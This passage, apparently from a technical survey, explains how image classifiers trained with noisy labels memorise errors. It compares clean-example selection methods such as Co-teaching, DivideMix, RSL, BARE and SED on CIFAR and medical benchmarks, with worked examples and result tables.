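Real training sets are finite, and a large network can memorise their wrong labels. Gui and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with ordinary cross-entropy and recorded the test accuracy twice, at the pass with the best validation accuracy and at the end of training. In pairwise noise, each class loses labels to the next class in the list. The share of correct labels in this table follows from their recipes:

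| Noise | Correct training labels | Accuracy at the best pass | Accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 30% | 73% | 88.3% | 72.1% |
| Uniform, 50% | 55% | 84.9% | 55.2% |
| Pairwise, 20% | 80% | 90.8% | 78.8% |
| Pairwise, 40% | 60% | 83.2% | 56.1% |
| Structured, 20% | 90% | 91.0% | 84.9% |
| Structured, 40% | 80% | 86.6% | 75.8% |

Every row satisfies diagonal dominance, so the noise would not reduce an ideal network's accuracy. The real networks' final accuracy was within about five points of the share of correct labels. This is probably because a network that has memorised its training set gives a new image the label of the most similar training images, and so repeats their errors at about the same rate. If so, most of the accuracy loss under structured noise is in the five noisy classes, but Gui and colleagues report only overall accuracy.

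Stopping early avoids much of this damage, but it helps less when the noise is concentrated in some classes. Pairwise noise at 20% and structured noise at 40% both make a fifth of the labels wrong. The networks reached 90.8% accuracy at their best pass with the pairwise noise but 86.6% with the structured noise, whose noisy classes are much closer to their tipping point.

A simplified classifier shows why closeness to the tipping point matters when data are limited. Suppose it gives a new truck the majority label of the n most similar training trucks, some of which are labelled "automobile":

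| Trucks consulted | Correct, if 20% are mislabelled | Correct, if 40% are mislabelled |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 60% |
| 5 | 94% | 68% |
| 25 | over 99.9% | 85% |
| 101 | over 99.9% | 98% |

Using the label of one truck is like memorising, and with unlimited data the classifier could use the labels of as many trucks as it needs. If the 40% of wrong labels were spread evenly over the nine other classes instead of all being "automobile", the most common label among just five trucks would be right about 88% of the time.

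Small classes therefore suffer most. CIFAR-100 has a tenth as many images per class as CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100 with 40% pairwise noise, Gui and colleagues' networks reached only 45.7% accuracy at the best pass and 44.4% at the end, compared with 68.2% at the best pass with 10% noise. Early stopping gained almost nothing because the networks never learned the right classes well.

Memorisation also makes the repaired cut less effective. The formula assumes that the network outputs q, but a network that has memorised its labels gives most training examples a probability near 0 or 1, and it tends to be overconfident about new examples too. Few scans then fall between 0.325 and 0.5, so moving the cut changes few predictions. For the cut to work, the model must be well calibrated to the noisy labels, which usually means stopping training early or using a simpler model.

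Zhu and colleagues trained only a linear classifier, using features that another network had learned without labels, and did nothing about the noise. A linear classifier has far less capacity than a full network to memorise wrong labels. In 2024 this method gave the best results so far on the human-labelled CIFAR datasets, where most pictures show one definite object. It would not by itself correct the decision boundary on data such as chest scans, where the signs of disease and health overlap.

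## Why selecting clean examples with one overall noise rate fails

Small-loss selection trains the network only on the examples with the lowest loss, to keep it from memorising wrong labels. The standard methods apply a single cut-off to the whole dataset, which works when every class is about equally noisy. When the noise is concentrated in a few classes, a single cut-off can discard every correct example of one class and keep most of the wrong labels of another.

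### Co-teaching and DivideMix

*Co-teaching* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2018) trains two networks together, with the same design but different random starting values. For each batch of 128 images, each network computes the loss of every image and picks the images with the smallest losses. The other network then trains on only those images. If a network trained on its own picks, it would fit any wrong label it had let through, which would lower that label's loss and get it picked again. Two networks make partly different mistakes, so each can filter out some of the other's.

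The share of each batch that a network keeps in pass T through the data is

R(T) = 1 − τ × min(T/10, 1),

where τ is the noise rate of the dataset. With τ at 20%, the networks drop 2% of each batch in the first pass, 4% in the second and 20% from the tenth pass onward. They start gently because memorisation usually comes late in training.

Han and colleagues gave the method the true noise rate and tested it on uniform and pairwise noise. On CIFAR-10 with 50% uniform noise, its accuracy averaged 74.0% over the last ten passes, against 48.9% for plain training. With 45% pairwise noise, the averages were 72.6% and 49.5%. Both kinds of noise flip labels at the same rate in every class, so one value of τ was right for all classes.

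They also tried wrong values of τ, on a set of handwritten digits:

| Share dropped, as a multiple of the true noise rate | Pairwise noise, 45% | Uniform noise, 50% | Uniform noise, 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 66.7% | 75.9% | 94.9% |
| 0.75 | 77.9% | 82.0% | 96.3% |
| 1 | 87.6% | 91.3% | 97.3% |
| 1.25 | 97.9% | 98.6% | 98.9% |
| 1.5 | 69.5% | 79.4% | 99.4% |

Dropping a fraction of examples equal to 1.25 times the noise rate worked better than dropping exactly the noise rate, but dropping 1.5 times the noise rate was far worse at the higher noise levels. If the classes in a dataset have different noise rates, a single drop rate τ is too low for some classes and too high for others.

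*DivideMix* (Li, Socher and Hoi, 2020) removed the need to know the noise rate. Before each pass, it fits a mixture of two bell curves to the losses of all training images, one for low losses and one for high. It treats the probability that an image's loss came from the low curve as the probability that its label is correct. Images with a probability of at least 0.5 keep their labels. The others stay in training without their labels, and two networks jointly guess new ones. As in Co-teaching, each network trains on the division that the other made.

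DivideMix also adjusts the labels it keeps by taking a weighted average of each label and the network's prediction. Suppose a truck is labelled "automobile", the mixture gives that label a 0.6 probability of being correct, and the network assigns 0.95 to truck and 0.05 to automobile. The new label is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.62 automobile and 0.38 truck. A further step then sharpens the result toward the larger value.

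Fitting a mixture to the losses avoids using a noise rate, but all classes still share one mixture and therefore one threshold between low and high losses.

### Why losses compare fairly only under the same label

As the previous section showed, if the noise is class-dependent and every image has one definite class, an ideal network gives an image of true class i the probabilities in row i of T. If that image is labelled j, its loss is therefore −ln Tᵢⱼ.

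If an image labelled j belongs to class j, its loss is −ln Tⱼⱼ. If it really belongs to class i, its loss is −ln Tᵢⱼ. Among images labelled j, the correctly labelled ones therefore have the smallest loss whenever Tⱼⱼ is larger than every other entry in column j. Gui and colleagues prove this as the theorem behind small-loss selection. Their condition also includes diagonal dominance, although the order of the losses depends only on the column.

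There is no similar guarantee for two images with different labels, because their losses come from different columns of T. A single cut-off can separate all the correct labels from all the wrong ones only if the smallest diagonal entry of T is larger than the largest off-diagonal entry.

Suppose there are ten classes of equal size, A to J. Class A keeps 40% of its labels, and the other 60% scatter evenly over the six classes D to I. Class B keeps 55% of its labels and loses 45% to C. All other classes are labelled perfectly. The overall noise rate is 10.5%, and an ideal network has these losses:

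| Images | Share of the data | Loss | Kept when 10.5% is dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classes C to J, correctly labelled | 80% | 0 | All |
| B labelled "B" | 5.5% | 0.598 | All |
| B labelled "C" | 4.5% | 0.799 | Eight ninths |
| A labelled "A" | 4% | 0.916 | None |
| A labelled "D" to "I" | 6% | 2.303 | None |

A method that knows the overall rate keeps the 89.5% of images with the smallest losses. The correctly labelled images of classes B to J make up 85.5% of the dataset, and the remaining 4% are B images labelled "C". This drops every image of class A, so a classifier trained on the rest can never predict A. An ideal network trained on all the labels would make no mistakes, because this T is diagonally dominant.

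Of the selected labels, 95.5% are still correct. Han and colleagues judged their selections by this share, which they call label precision, but it can be high even when a class has vanished from the selection.

Changing the cut-off doesn't solve the problem. Dropping 14.5% of the data removes every wrong label but still loses class A. Dropping only 6% keeps class A but also keeps all of B's wrong labels. In that case 95.2% of the kept labels are correct, slightly less than in the selection that loses a class. Ranking the images by loss within each label would work here, because among images labelled "C", the true C images have a loss of 0 and the B images have a loss of 0.799.

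Co-teaching ranks images within each batch of 128. Some batches happen to hold more images of class A than the method drops, so it keeps the surplus. If the losses stayed at their ideal values, it would keep perhaps a fifth of the correct A labels. But the networks train only on the kept images. Because few of these are A images, the networks give "A" a lower probability, which further raises the losses of the remaining A images. Exchanging picks helps little, because both networks learn from data with the same T and tend to rank the classes in the same order.

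*Rank-Variance Scores for Importance Sampling and Data Pruning under Label Contamination* (2026) compares three ways of choosing a subset of noisy data, and the cleanest subset gave the lowest accuracy. That subset kept the images with the highest clean probability under DivideMix's mixture model. It had 0.05% wrong labels and gave 77.4% accuracy. The subset with the most wrong labels, 7.2%, gave the highest accuracy, 81.9%. The images with the lowest losses are mostly easy ones, and a network learns less from them.

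### What happened on CIFAR-10

Gui and colleagues also trained networks with Co-teaching on the noisy versions of CIFAR-10 from the previous section. The table sets the results beside those of plain training:

| Noise | Plain, best pass | Co-teaching, best pass | Plain, end | Co-teaching, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 30% | 88.3% | 89.8% | 72.1% | 89.0% |
| Uniform, 50% | 84.9% | 85.1% | 55.2% | 85.1% |
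| Pairwise, 20% | 90.8% | 89.4% | 78.8% | 89.0% |
| Pairwise, 40% | 83.2% | 78.2% | 56.1% | 71.8% |
| Structured, 20% | 91.0% | 89.7% | 84.9% | 89.6% |
| Structured, 40% | 86.6% | 80.6% | 75.8% | 77.8% |

With 30% uniform noise, Co-teaching beats plain training both at the best pass and at the end. With 40% structured noise, it is six points worse at the best pass and only two points better at the end. So selection does limit memorisation, but plain training does better if you can tell when to stop. Two later methods that build on Co-teaching, Co-teaching+ and JoCoR, also did worse than plain training under 40% structured noise, reaching 81.5% and 83.6% at their best passes.

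The comparison is fair only if Co-teaching was given the right noise rate. Under "40% structured noise", only 20% of the labels are wrong, so a method set to drop 40% of the examples would discard at least a quarter of the correctly labelled ones. Gui and colleagues write that Co-teaching kept a share of 1 − η of the examples. They call η the "true noise rate" there and define it elsewhere as the overall noise rate. Both descriptions suggest that η was 20%, so Co-teaching probably had the correct overall rate and still did worse.

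Their count of the selected labels is consistent with this. Under 40% structured noise, 90.6% of the labels that Co-teaching selected were correct. If it kept 80% of the images, it kept about 38% of the wrong labels and discarded an equal number of correct ones.

The theorem alone doesn't explain this result. Under the CIFAR-10 pattern with a flip probability of 0.4, the smallest diagonal entry of T is 0.6 and the largest other entry is 0.4, so a single cut-off would work for an ideal network, but it leaves little room for error. Gui and colleagues show that the losses keep their order if every probability the network gives is off by less than half the gap between the two entries. Among images labelled "automobile", the entries are 1 for automobiles and 0.4 for trucks, so errors of up to 0.3 do no harm. Ranking the whole dataset together also compares the mislabelled trucks with correctly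 labelled cats, whose entry is 0.6. This shrinks the margin to 0.1, and a real network's errors are often larger.

Gui and colleagues plotted the distribution of losses on CIFAR-10. It had two clear peaks under uniform noise, blurred peaks under pairwise noise, and an irregular shape under structured noise, where losses for the five unaffected classes were concentrated near zero. The average loss of correctly labelled examples also differed between classes, most of all under structured noise.

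Co-teaching also did worse than plain training under pairwise noise, where every class has the same flip rate. Unequal rates can't explain that result, so something else about structured noise must also make selection harder.

### Wrong labels that come mostly from one class

*Mitigating Memorization in Sample Selection for Learning with Noisy Labels* (Kong, Lee and colleagues, 2021) attributes the pairwise result to similarity among the mislabelled images. When most of the wrong images under one label come from the same true class, they look alike, so a network learns them as a pattern early in training, just as it learns the correct ones.

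The loss formula leads to the same conclusion. If 40% of a class's images are mislabelled, the correctly labelled ones have an ideal loss of 0.51. The mislabelled images have a loss of 3.1 if their labels are spread evenly over nine other classes, which makes them stand out. If their labels all go to one class, their loss is 0.92, much closer to 0.51.

Early in training, Kong and colleagues examined the images that shared one label. Under pairwise noise, many mislabelled images ranked high enough to be selected as clean. The researchers also tested "mixed" noise, in which 24% of a class's labels move to one other class and 2% move to each of the remaining eight. There, the mislabelled images that were selected came from the 24% flip.

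These are their test errors with 40% noise, each at its best pass. Tiny-ImageNet is a set of 100,000 small training images in 200 classes:

| Dataset and noise | Plain training | Co-teaching | One network with a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, uniform | 43.5% | 37.5% | 38.3% |
| CIFAR-100, mixed | 47.6% | 45.7% | 37.8% |
| CIFAR-100, pairwise | 53.2% | 51.8% | 36.6% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, uniform | 64.6% | 60.9% | 61.0% |
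| Tiny-ImageNet, mixed | 66.4% | 66.8% | 60.9% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, pairwise | 69.9% | 71.5% | 62.5% |

On CIFAR-100, Co-teaching reduces error by six points under uniform noise and by less than two under pairwise noise. On Tiny-ImageNet, it does slightly worse than plain training under pairwise noise. The overall noise rate is 40% throughout, so these differences come from where the wrong labels go.

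The last column shows Kong and colleagues' remedy. For each label, they average the network's predictions over all images with that label. If many trucks are labelled "automobile", this average gives "truck" a noticeable probability. An image labelled "automobile" then ranks lower if the network gives it a high probability of being a truck. The method still keeps one overall share of each batch, so it corrects the order of the examples but not the number kept from each class.

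The two studies disagree about whether Co-teaching beats plain training on CIFAR-10. With 40% pairwise noise, Kong and colleagues measured an error of 15.3% for Co-teaching and 18.4% for plain training, while Gui and colleagues measured 21.8% and 16.8%. They used different networks and training schedules, so a difference of a few points between selection and plain training is weak evidence about other projects. The drop in Co-teaching's advantage from uniform to pairwise noise on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet is more reliable, because one group measured it under one set-up.

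### How DivideMix copes with structured noise

DivideMix is the strongest evidence that a single cut-off can work. With 40% structured noise on CIFAR-10, it reached 93.4% accuracy at its best training pass and 92.1% over the last ten, while plain training reached 85.0% and 72.3%. Its best accuracy was close to the 94.6% it reached under 50% uniform noise.

Li, Socher and Hoi had to change their method to handle structured noise. The network first trains for ten passes on all the labels, as a warm-up before the data is divided. Under structured noise, it quickly fits the wrong labels during this warm-up and becomes overconfident, so most losses fall close to zero and the mixture can't separate them. An earlier version of the idea, which used a different family of curves, also failed on such noise. Li, Socher and Hoi switched to bell curves and added a penalty for confident predictions during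 the warm-up, which spreads the losses out again.

Removing DivideMix's relabelling step, which averages kept labels with the network's predictions, lowered accuracy from 93.4% to 87.7% under 40% structured noise but made no difference at the best pass under 50% uniform noise. This is probably because the mixture lets many more wrong labels through under structured noise, and relabelling then corrects them. DivideMix's results are therefore good evidence for correcting labels, but they don't show that a single cut-off sorts the labels well.

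Several later papers replace the single threshold. *Combating Noisy Labels through Fostering Self- and Neighbor-Consistency* (2026) compares ways of setting thresholds and reports that a separate threshold for each class gave the highest accuracy. A single threshold from a mixture model did about as well as a simple average.

The problem also appears outside ordinary photographs. *Collaborative Learning of Scattering and Deep Features for SAR Target Recognition* (2025), on radar images, and *Dynamical Label Augmentation and Calibration for Noisy Electronic Health Records* (2025) both note that losses are distributed differently from class to class, and fit one mixture per class. *Interpretable Human-Label-Free Deep Learning for Real-Bogus Classification with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) separates real short-lived events from false detections in telescope images. The false detections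 have far more label noise, and the paper warns that a single drop rate may discard rare, informative real events because their losses are high, while leaving the noise among the false detections in place.

### Rare classes in medical images

Rare classes can disappear in the same way, even when all classes have equal flip rates. Ma, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels*, compared ten methods with plain training on seven datasets. Their benchmark, LNMBench, covers these images:

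| Dataset | Images | Class sizes | Source of the noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| PathMNIST | 107,180 patches of bowel tissue | Nearly equal | Artificial |
| DermaMNIST | 10,015 skin lesions | Unequal | Artificial |
| BloodMNIST | 17,092 blood cells | Unequal | Artificial |
| OrganCMNIST | 23,660 slices of CT scans | Unequal | Artificial |
| DRTiD | 3,100 photographs of the retina | Unequal | Community health workers |
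| Kaggle DR+ | 88,702 photographs of the retina | Unequal | Clinical labelling |
| CheXpert | 224,316 chest X-rays | Unequal | Labels extracted from reports |

Ma and colleagues added uniform noise to PathMNIST and instance-dependent noise to all four artificial sets, at rates of 20%, 50% and 90%. To make the instance-dependent noise, they trained a classifier on clean images and drew a flip rate for each training image from a bell curve centred on the chosen rate. When a label flipped, they picked the new one from the classifier's probabilities for the other classes, so that wrong labels went to classes the image resembled. All methods used a ResNet-50 network, and the results are averages over three runs.

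The table gives the highest test accuracy at any pass. Nobody could pick that pass in practice without clean test labels, so these figures flatter all the methods, including plain training. T-Revision and VolMinNet are methods that estimate T:

| Data | Plain | Co-teaching | DivideMix | T-Revision | VolMinNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PathMNIST, 20% noise | 93.3% | 94.1% | 96.1% | 91.6% | 91.5% |
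| PathMNIST, 50% noise | 76.6% | 91.9% | 92.3% | 74.1% | 77.2% |
| DermaMNIST, 20% noise | 80.6% | 74.4% | 75.0% | 73.2% | 72.7% |
| DermaMNIST, 50% noise | 69.6% | 70.1% | 66.9% | 35.7% | 39.6% |
| DRTiD | 61.5% | 48.2% | 53.6% | 54.2% | 59.5% |
| Kaggle DR+ | 70.7% | 62.9% | 67.4% | 58.4% | 61.6% |
| CheXpert | 43.1% | 37.2% | 33.6% | 40.5% | 39.4% |

The noise on the artificial sets is instance-dependent. At 90% noise every method collapsed, on every dataset.

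Selection works very well on PathMNIST, where the classes are nearly equal in size, and badly on DermaMNIST. Ma and colleagues examined the DermaMNIST failure class by class at 20% noise. Co-teaching kept almost all the correctly labelled images of class 5, the most common one. Early in training it discarded every correctly labelled image of classes 3 and 6, and its accuracy on both was zero. It kept most of the correctly labelled images of the other classes, along with many mislabelled ones.

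Even on class 5, Co-teaching did no better than plain training, because many mislabelled class 5 images also had low losses and were selected. DISC, which adjusts its selection for each image, also discarded all the correct images of class 3. It did best on class 5, because it corrects the labels of most mislabelled images in that class.

Overall accuracy hides much of this. Class 5 makes up about two thirds of DermaMNIST, so a classifier that always predicted it would be right about 67% of the time. At the end of training, DivideMix was 66.7% accurate with 20% noise and 66.9% accurate with 50% noise, so it may have been predicting class 5 almost every time.

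The cause here is class size, unlike in the ten-class example. Classes 3 and 6 have roughly 80 and 100 of the 7,008 training images. Their labels were no more likely to be flipped than those of class 5, because every image drew its flip rate from the same bell curve, whatever its class. Class size doesn't appear in the formula −ln Tᵢⱼ, so an ideal network would learn a rare class as well as a common one if the images are clear. Early in training, however, a network has seen few examples of class 3 and gives that label a low probability. Correctly labelled images of class 3 therefore have higher losses than most mislabelled images, and selection removes them before the network can learn the class.

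The share of wrong labels also differs between classes when some are rarer than others, as with the diseased scans in the first section. At a 20% flip rate, about 940 examples of class 5 are given other labels. If a tenth of them were labelled class 3, they would outnumber the 64 or so correct labels in that class.

To isolate the effect of class size, Ma and colleagues removed images from PathMNIST until its largest class was 100 times the size of its smallest, and added the same kind of noise. On the original PathMNIST with 20% noise, Co-teaching and DISC beat plain training in every class. On the unequal version, both beat plain training in overall accuracy (90.3% and 91.5% against 88.2%) but did worse than it on the rare classes. CDR, which doesn't select examples but limits how much it updates the parameters that seem to fit wrong labels, beat plain training in every class.

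The datasets with real noise have both rare classes and unequal error rates, so we can't tell how much each contributes to the failures. On DRTiD, whose five classes run from a healthy retina to the most advanced stage of diabetic eye disease, Co-teaching matched plain training on the first three classes and failed completely on the last two. If the class numbers follow severity, it missed the patients who most need treatment. On Kaggle DR+ it recognised only the first class. On CheXpert, the three methods that Ma and colleagues examined class by class beat plain training only on the most common finding.

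According to Ma and colleagues, DivideMix's penalty for confident predictions keeps the network from fitting wrong labels during the warm-up, but it also delays confident predictions for rare classes, whose losses are already high. The penalty may therefore hurt when class sizes are unequal, even though it helps with structured noise when they are equal.

### Methods that estimate the noise of each class

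T-Revision and VolMinNet each estimate a full T instead of a single noise rate, and train the network through T. T-Revision starts from an estimate and adjusts it during training, while VolMinNet uses the smallest-shape method from the section on measurement.

The two methods did well only when there was little noise. On PathMNIST with 20% uniform noise, both reached about 96% accuracy, against 94.4% for plain training. With 50% uniform noise, both had a lower best accuracy than plain training, and by the end of training they had fallen to 52% and 57%. On DermaMNIST with 50% instance-dependent noise, they reached little more than half the accuracy of plain training. Their best accuracy was also lower than plain training's on all three datasets with real noise.

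Ma and colleagues also measured the error in VolMinNet's estimate of T under uniform noise. Accuracy was higher when the error was smaller, and the error grew sharply once more than half the labels were wrong.

These results leave open whether a matrix helps against structured noise. Both methods assume that the noise depends only on the class, which is false for most of the benchmark's noise. The artificial noise also flipped labels at about the same rate in every class, so a method that allows for different rates had little to gain. The benchmark does show that a badly estimated T can do more harm than ignoring the noise, particularly when some classes have fewer than a hundred examples for estimating their rows.

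## Selecting clean examples class by class

A selection method can avoid most of the failures of a single cut-off by ranking each image only against images with the same label. It must then decide how many images to keep under each label, using either an estimate of that label's noise or a rule that replaces the estimate.

### Ranking within labels and setting quotas

The method of Gui and colleagues, called RSL, works in four steps:

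1. Train a network on all the noisy data (for 200 passes on CIFAR-10) and record every image's loss after each pass.
2. Average each image's losses over all the passes.
3. Within each observed label, sort the images by average loss and keep a quota of those with the lowest.
4. Train on the kept images alone, with the same schedule.

The averaging matters because a single image's loss fluctuates from pass to pass. In the pairs of images that Gui and colleagues plotted, the average loss of the correctly labelled image stayed below that of the mislabelled one, although their losses on individual passes often crossed.

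The quota for a label starts from the share of its images to keep:

kept share = max{1 − (1 + β)η, (1 − β)(1 − η)}.

Here η is the label's noise rate, and β is a safety margin, normally 0.2. The first expression is larger when η is below one half, and the second is larger above that. In the example of the 10,000 scans, 198 of the 288 scans labelled "diseased" are healthy, so η is 68.75%. The first expression gives 17.5% and the second 25%, so RSL would keep 72 scans, 18 fewer than the 90 correctly labelled ones.

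The paper calls η only the "noise rate", but its quotas for structured noise confirm that η is the wrong-label share. With a flip probability of 0.4, the quota for the label "airplane" is 4,600 images, which equals 7,000 × (1 − 1.2 × 2/7). If η were the flip rate, which is zero for airplanes, the quota would be all 7,000.

### Balanced classes or more data

Keeping these shares can leave the classes badly unequal. Under the CIFAR-10 pattern, RSL would keep 5,000 frogs but only 2,600 cats, although the dataset holds equal numbers of each. So Gui and colleagues add a cap:

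quota = min{γ × p × m, kept share × n}.

In this formula, n is the number of images with the label and p is the share of the data that truly belongs to the class. The value m is the largest total that could be selected with every class in its true proportion. It equals the smallest value of (kept share × n) / p across the labels. Here cats and dogs have the smallest value, 2,600 / 0.1 = 26,000.

The parameter γ controls how far the selection may depart from the true proportions. At γ = 1 every label gets 2,600 images. At γ = 25/13, about 1.92, the cap no longer affects any label. The default is halfway between the two, at 19/13, which caps each label at 3,800:

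| Label | Images with the label | Of these, correct | Equal quotas | Middle setting | No cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| airplane, automobile, horse (each) | 7,000 | 5,000 | 2,600 | 3,800 | 4,600 |
| bird, deer, truck (each) | 3,000 | 3,000 | 2,600 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| cat, dog (each) | 5,000 | 3,000 | 2,600 | 2,600 | 2,600 |
| frog, ship (each) | 5,000 | 5,000 | 2,600 | 3,800 | 5,000 |
| Total | 50,000 | 40,000 | 26,000 | 33,200 | 38,000 |

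Equal quotas waste 14,000 correct labels, including nearly half of the frogs and ships, whose labels are all correct. The middle setting keeps 7,200 more images than equal quotas do, at the price of some imbalance. Gui and colleagues compared the three settings on this noise, using a version of RSL that also trains on the unselected images with guessed labels:

| Setting | Accuracy at the best pass | Accuracy at the end |
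|---|---|---|
| Equal quotas | 90.8% | 90.3% |
| Middle setting | 91.2% | 90.6% |
| No cap | 89.2% | 85.7% |

The setting that kept the most images did worst, and the other two did almost equally well. Because the unselected images stayed in training, discarding a correct label did less harm than removing the image would have. At a flip probability of 0.2, equal quotas and the middle setting were again nearly equal, at 93.2% and 93.1%.

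The cap removes more examples when a class has lost many of its members to another label. In the invented clothing shop, an audit found wrong-label shares of 15% for "jacket", 10% for "windbreaker" and 2% for "dress". The kept shares alone would give 4,920 jackets, 880 windbreakers and 2,928 dresses. But nearly half of the true windbreakers are labelled "jacket", so windbreakers make up 17.4% of the shop's stock but only 10% of its labels. Matching the stock's proportions exactly would then allow only 5,057 photographs in all, and the middle setting would allow about 7,000. Flip rates therefore affect RSL indirectly, because they determine the true class sizes that the cap depends on. Someone who doesn't know those sizes has to estimate them from the audit as well.

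### What ranking by class gains

Gui and colleagues measured the precision of several selections, meaning the share of selected labels that are correct. To separate the effect of averaging from the effect of ranking by class, they also tested average losses ranked over the whole dataset:

| Noise on CIFAR-10 | Co-teaching | Average loss, whole dataset | Average loss, class by class |
|---|---|---|---|
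| Uniform, 50% | 92.25% | 94.59% | 94.65% |
| Pairwise, 40% | 81.36% | 84.60% | 84.68% |
| Structured, 20% | 96.55% | 97.08% | 99.38% |
| Structured, 40% | 90.58% | 91.98% | 94.96% |

Averaging helps with every kind of noise. Ranking by class adds less than 0.1 points when all classes are equally noisy, but two to three points under structured noise. Assuming each method kept 40,000 of the 50,000 images under 40% structured noise, Co-teaching kept about 3,800 wrong labels and class-by-class selection kept about 2,000.

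The comparison favours the class-by-class method. Keeping 80% of every label could not give a precision above 90.5%, because 1,000 of the 4,000 images kept as "cat" would have to be mislabelled, as would 1,000 of those kept as "dog". If the selection was that large, it must have used a separate, correct rate for each label, while Co-teaching had one rate for the whole dataset. Some of the three-point gain therefore comes from knowing these rates, and a project with only rough estimates of them would probably gain less.

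RSL's accuracy on clean test images improves by a smaller amount:

| Noise on CIFAR-10 | Plain training, best pass | RSL, best pass | RSL, end | RSL with guessed labels, best pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 50% | 84.9% | 88.2% | 87.9% | 93.4% |
| Pairwise, 40% | 83.2% | 86.7% | 86.6% | 89.3% |
| Structured, 20% | 91.0% | 91.3% | 91.2% | 93.1% |
| Structured, 40% | 86.6% | 87.9% | 87.9% | 91.2% |

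Under 40% structured noise, RSL beats plain training by only 1.3 points at the best pass. By the end of training it is 12 points ahead, because plain training has memorised the wrong labels. The main benefit of RSL is therefore that users don't have to guess when to stop training. It also avoids the loss that Co-teaching had on the same data.

The results in the last column are another three points higher because the training also uses the unselected images. Gui and colleagues treat these images as unlabelled and train on them with MixMatch, which uses the network's own predictions as labels. They also give less weight to the more doubtful selected images. Within each label, the image with the highest loss gets 0.7 times the weight of the one with the lowest.

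Selection can discard too much data. On CIFAR-100 with 40% pairwise noise, RSL reached 53.6% accuracy, against 54.4% for JoCoR, which kept more of the data. RSL's advantage also shrinks when the noise rate of each class is unknown. For 50 classes of WebVision, Gui and colleagues had only an overall noise estimate of 20%, so they kept the best-ranked 76% of the examples with each label. RSL's accuracy was 65.6%, against 65.3% for JoCoR, 63.6% for Co-teaching and 58.2% for plain training.

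Gui and colleagues tested how much errors in the estimated rates matter by varying the margin β, reasoning that a larger margin has the same effect as a higher estimate. With 40% structured noise, accuracy stayed between 90.4% and 91.2% for margins from 0 to 0.3. With 40% pairwise noise, it rose from 85.2% to 90.8% over the same range, so keeping fewer examples helps when classes are hard to separate. But changing β shifts every label's estimate in the same direction, so the test doesn't cover the errors from an audit of 30 images per label, which gives estimates that are too high for some labels and too low for others.

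### Thresholds that need no noise rates

Several methods set a cut-off for each label from the network's own predictions. The simplest is BARE, from Patel and Sastry's *Adaptive Sample Selection for Robust Learning under Label Noise* (2021). For each label in a batch, BARE computes the mean and standard deviation of the probabilities that the network gives to that label on the images that carry it. It keeps the images whose probability is at least the mean plus one standard deviation. It has no noise rate to set, and it trains only one network, so 200 passes on CIFAR-10 took 931 seconds, compared with 826 for plain training and 1,688 for Co-teaching.

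On CIFAR-10 with 40% structured noise, BARE reached 70.6% accuracy, Co-teaching 65.3% and plain training 64.1%. These numbers are low because the network had only four convolutional layers. Co-teaching was also at a disadvantage, because Patel and Sastry set it to drop 40% of the images, twice the true share of wrong labels. In their test with an irregular transition matrix, BARE beat Co-teaching by 76.2% to 71.9%, but Co-teaching again dropped 40% of the images when only 16% of the labels were wrong.

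BARE's published rule should keep at most half of the images under nearly every label, because in any set of numbers that aren't all equal, at most half can lie at or above the mean plus one standard deviation. Yet Patel and Sastry report that BARE kept about 80% of the data under this noise. The code may differ from the formula, so anyone who implements BARE from the paper should check what share of the images it keeps.

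*Foster Adaptivity and Balance in Learning with Noisy Labels* (Sheng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) presents SED, a method that starts from one selection threshold for the whole dataset and scales it for each class. The shared threshold is the average probability that the network gives to the observed labels. The scaling factor for a class is its average predicted probability over all images, divided by the highest such average among the classes. Classes that the network rarely predicts therefore get lower thresholds. Both averages are moving averages, so they change slowly from pass to pass.

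The CIFAR-10 pattern with a flip probability of 0.4 shows what the scaling does. For an ideal network, the average probability of the observed labels is 0.76. The average probability of a class is then just the share of the data carrying its label, which is 0.14 for "automobile", 0.10 for "cat" and 0.06 for "truck":

| Label | Probability of the label, correct images | Probability of the label, wrong images | Shared threshold | Scaled threshold |
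|---|---|---|---|---|
| airplane, automobile, horse | 1 | 0.4 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| bird, deer, truck | 0.6 | no wrong images | 0.76 | 0.33 |
| cat, dog | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.76 | 0.54 |
| frog, ship | 1 | no wrong images | 0.76 | 0.54 |

The shared threshold alone would exclude every image labelled bird, deer, truck, cat or dog. The scaled thresholds sort all the images correctly, though the margin for cats and dogs is small.

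The scaling works here only because most of the noisy classes have also lost labels. Suppose only cats and dogs swap 40% of their labels and the other eight classes are clean. All ten labels are then equally common, so every label gets the same threshold of 0.90 and no cat or dog passes it. SED relabels the rejected images instead of discarding them, using a slowly updated copy of the network. An ideal network would label them all correctly, so the failed selection would do little harm, but with a real network the result depends on how accurate the new labels are.

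Sheng and colleagues tested SED with and without its class-balancing parts on CIFAR-100 with artificial noise, which they call CIFAR100N, though it isn't the human-labelled CIFAR-100N. Class balancing raised accuracy from 52.8% to 58.8% with 40% asymmetric noise, and by 2.4 points with 20% uniform noise. The class-balancing parts also weight the relabelled images by class, so these results don't isolate the effect of the thresholds. A separate test with 50% uniform noise does isolate it. Selection with the shared threshold alone reached 53.4%, and adding the scaling raised this to 58.2%. Every class has the same flip rate under uniform noise, so that gain must come from differences in how hard the classes are to learn.

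*Combating Noisy Labels through Fostering Self- and Neighbor-Consistency* sets the threshold in a third way. It uses a separate threshold for each class, which performed better in its comparison. Each image gets a score from 0 to 1 for how closely the network's prediction matches the label. The threshold for a label is the average score of the images with that label, smoothed over past training passes. An image below the threshold can still count as clean if its ten nearest neighbours all have its label and their average score is high enough.

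This rule works when cat and dog images have swapped labels, because the correctly labelled images score above their label's average and the mislabelled ones score below it. It works less well for a label with no errors. Some of the 3,000 correct truck images will always score below the truck average, so the rule treats them as suspect.

With 40% asymmetric noise on CIFAR-100, the full method reached 61.6% accuracy, against 38.5% for an earlier version with one threshold for all classes and 27.3% for plain training. The two versions also differ in how they use neighbours and relabel images, so the thresholds account for only part of the 23-point gap. On ANIMAL-10N, which has light, real-world label noise, the full method reached 86.2%, against 79.4% for plain training.

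### Equal quotas from one overall rate

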